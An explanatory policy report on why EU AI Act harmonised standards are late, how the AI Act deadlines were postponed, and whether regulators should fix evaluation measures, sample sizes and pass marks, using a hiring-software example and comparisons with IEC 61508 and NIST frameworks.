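A harmonised standard is a technical document that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request to show how companies can meet a legal duty. A standard for hiring software might define a failure as the rejection of a suitable candidate, require a test on 1,000 suitable candidates drawn from real applications, and set the maximum share the software may reject. The provider would know what "appropriate" means before testing. With 1,000 candidates, a measured rejection rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points.

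Two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, gave the work to a joint committee called JTC 21. After the committee drafts a standard, national standards bodies comment and vote on it in a stage called the enquiry. Normally, they also hold a formal vote on the final text. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks whether the standard accurately reflects the Act. If it does, the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal.

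Once a standard is on that list, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume the company meets the legal duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A company may use another method, but it must then prove that the method is good enough. The presumption gives companies a reason to follow a voluntary standard, and it means legislators don't have to settle technical details such as sample sizes.

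### Late standards and later deadlines

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that CEN and CENELEC missed both that deadline and an extension to August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

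*AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards portal Portail Qualité, gives a more encouraging count of 18 JTC 21 documents published and 35 in development as of July. But the published ones it names include technical reports and a standard on the skills of AI ethicists, which wouldn't help a provider test its system.

The quality management standard took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Such standards deal with how a company organises its work, so the hiring software company could have good testing procedures and still test for the wrong thing.

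Progress on accuracy and robustness is harder to follow. The Serbian standards institute, ISS, lists a draft on both subjects whose comment period closed in January 2026. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists a separate part on accuracy, so the committee seems to have split the draft since then. DIN, Germany's standards body, still uses the old title in its *AI trustworthiness framework* and dates a draft to January 2027, but its summary describes a standard on transparency.

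Even the finished standard may not settle the hiring example. StandICT.eu describes the accuracy part as not specific to any sector, and a standard that covers both hiring software and medical devices is unlikely to set one pass mark for both. It may only cover how to choose a metric, which would leave the provider free to justify its 95%. More specific documents could give more guidance. JTC 21 is also drafting evaluation methods for computer vision, and an international committee is drafting some for language processing.

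In his newsletter, Adam Leon Smith gives several reasons for the delay. The standards are complex, the standards bodies have limited resources, and the timetable was tight from the start. JTC 21 has to reach consensus among a very large and varied membership. Some of the Act's requirements also have no counterpart in existing international work, so the committee can't adopt an existing standard for them. These reasons are plausible, since aviation's committee has been working on machine learning since 2019 and covers only one industry.

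In October 2025 the standards bodies decided to speed up the work. If the enquiry on a draft is positive, they will skip the formal vote. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the committee will deal with any comments in the next version. The standards bodies also planned a smaller group to finish the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that these steps could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

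The EU also postponed the duties themselves. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. Stand-alone high-risk systems such as hiring software must now comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

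Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* gives late standards as the main reason for postponing the first date. CMS also cites late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. When the Commission proposed the delay, its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen denied that the EU was backing down, but TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* notes that large technology companies had lobbied for easier rules. An industry group quoted in IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* argued that companies should get the same extra time that policymakers had given themselves. Companies that wanted a delay could make a good argument from the missing standards, so it is hard to separate the effect of lobbying from that of late standards.

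IAPP also reports that the standards bodies now aim to finish by the end of 2026. That would give companies that make hiring software about eleven months to test against the final text, and less if they wait for the Commission's review. If the standards are late, the duties will apply anyway unless the EU changes the law again. The Act lets the Commission write its own technical rules, called common specifications, when suitable standards are missing.

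### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Developers of models such as GPT and Gemini have had separate duties under the Act since August 2025. According to the European Parliament briefing, the Commission had not requested standards for these models as of October 2026. The Commission instead refers developers to a voluntary code of practice, but following it doesn't give them a presumption of conformity.

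Under the code's chapter on safety and security, developers of the most capable models are expected to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. They can express the estimate in words, such as a rating of "moderate", or in numbers, such as a percentage range for probability and a range in euros for damage.

Developers also have to define levels of risk in advance, decide which are acceptable and leave a safety margin for uncertainty. Benjamin and colleagues recommend a similar margin to space agencies. But a margin is hard to check when the risk estimate is a word rather than a number, as Anthropic's was for sabotage.

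### What other technical documents specify

IEC 61508, the safety standard for electronic systems, shows that a standard can include a measure, a sample size and a pass mark. For a system that seldom has to act, the second of the standard's four safety levels requires a probability of failure on demand below 1 in 100. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 299 demands without a failure, and an annex covers such tests.

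The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are writing a similar document for AI, TS 22440, which Portail Qualité listed as still in development in July 2026. An ISO/IEC technical report from 2024, TR 5469, sorts AI components by how far existing safety standards can cover them, but it offers advice, not requirements. Another planned standard, ISO/IEC 4213, covers how to measure the performance of classifiers like the hiring software. It could standardise how companies calculate a figure without specifying how good the figure has to be.

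NIST's risk management framework is voluntary and applies to any AI system. Pan and colleagues summarise its four functions as assigning responsibility, understanding the context, measuring and monitoring, and reducing risk. Under the framework, organisations should demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable before they deploy it, but they decide how much risk to accept.

In August 2026 NIST released a draft method for designing such tests, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation first states what it wants to know, then designs the tests, runs them and interprets the results. The airline in the earlier example might start by asking how often its agent decides refund claims wrongly. It would then have to define failure, choose a sample of claims and set an acceptable failure rate. Marks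 (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, notes that the draft has no standard list of tests that every system must pass, and considers this a strength.

| Document | Measure | Sample size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Probability of failure | Annex on statistical tests | Four levels |
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Provider chooses | None | Provider sets an "appropriate" threshold |
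| EU code of practice | Probability and severity, in numbers or words | None | Developer chooses |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Not yet published | Not yet published | Not yet published |
| NIST risk framework | Organisation chooses | None | None |
| NIST TEVV-Athlon draft | Organisation chooses | Organisation chooses | No common one |

NIST has also published more specific statistical guidance, which separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions (Jamison, 2026, *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*). For GPT-5.5 on GAIA, the margin of error was more than twice as large for the wider population as for the fixed set. A provider that declares only the smaller margin therefore overstates how precise its figure is for a customer with new questions.

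### Audits and pledges in the United States

American legislators have turned to outside audits in bills such as SB 315 in Illinois and AB 1405 in California. The California bill, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to register with the state. An auditor could confirm that the hiring software sorted 950 of 1,000 applications correctly, but without a standard, they would have no agreed basis for judging whether that was good enough.

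Under the White House accord of September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia voluntarily pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that, without uniform rules, evaluators have less power than the companies they assess and may have conflicts of interest. An evaluator that depends on a developer for access and payment would struggle to insist on a measure the developer dislikes.

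### Whether to fix a measure now

People who want to wait argue that the available measures are too poor to put into a standard. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to use a test to learn much about how a system behaves outside the tested settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said evaluations become less accurate as systems become more complex.

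A required measure can also become worse because companies aim for it. According to Marks, NIST's draft warns of this effect, known as Goodhart's law, and recommends combining several kinds of evaluation, including tests in real use. A presumption of conformity could strengthen the effect. Once the hiring software company has passed the standard test, it has little legal reason to look for other failures, while a competitor with a better test has to pay to prove that its method is adequate. Regulators can also require a poor measure of safety, as California did with its disengagement reports.

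The argument for acting now is that buyers can't compare products without a common measure. Suppose a second company's software accepts 90 of the 100 suitable candidates and 90 of the 900 unsuitable ones. It is right 900 times, so its accuracy is 90%, but it wrongly rejects 10 suitable candidates, while the first product rejects 40. An employer who compares accuracy will choose the first product. If the second company declares the share of suitable candidates its software finds, 90%, instead of its accuracy, the employer can't compare the two. Rejected candidates have the most reason to care which software is used, but they don't choose it.

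Some buyers and courts can manage without a standard. A large employer can write its own acceptance test into the contract, as factories do for new tools, though a small firm has little power to insist on one. The tribunal in the Air Canada case didn't need a failure rate to award damages for one wrong answer. But a court deciding whether rejecting 40% of suitable candidates is "appropriate" would need evidence of what other software achieves, and providers don't have to use the same method to measure that.

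The argument for waiting is strongest for pass marks, which could soon be out of date. It is weaker for rules on how companies report their tests, because companies need to state the number of tests, the source of the test cases and the number of each kind of error however good the models are. The hiring software company already has the four counts in its results table, so publishing them would take almost no extra work. An employer could use them to calculate the share of suitable candidates rejected, or the error rate for its own mix of applicants, and a later standard could set a limit on either.
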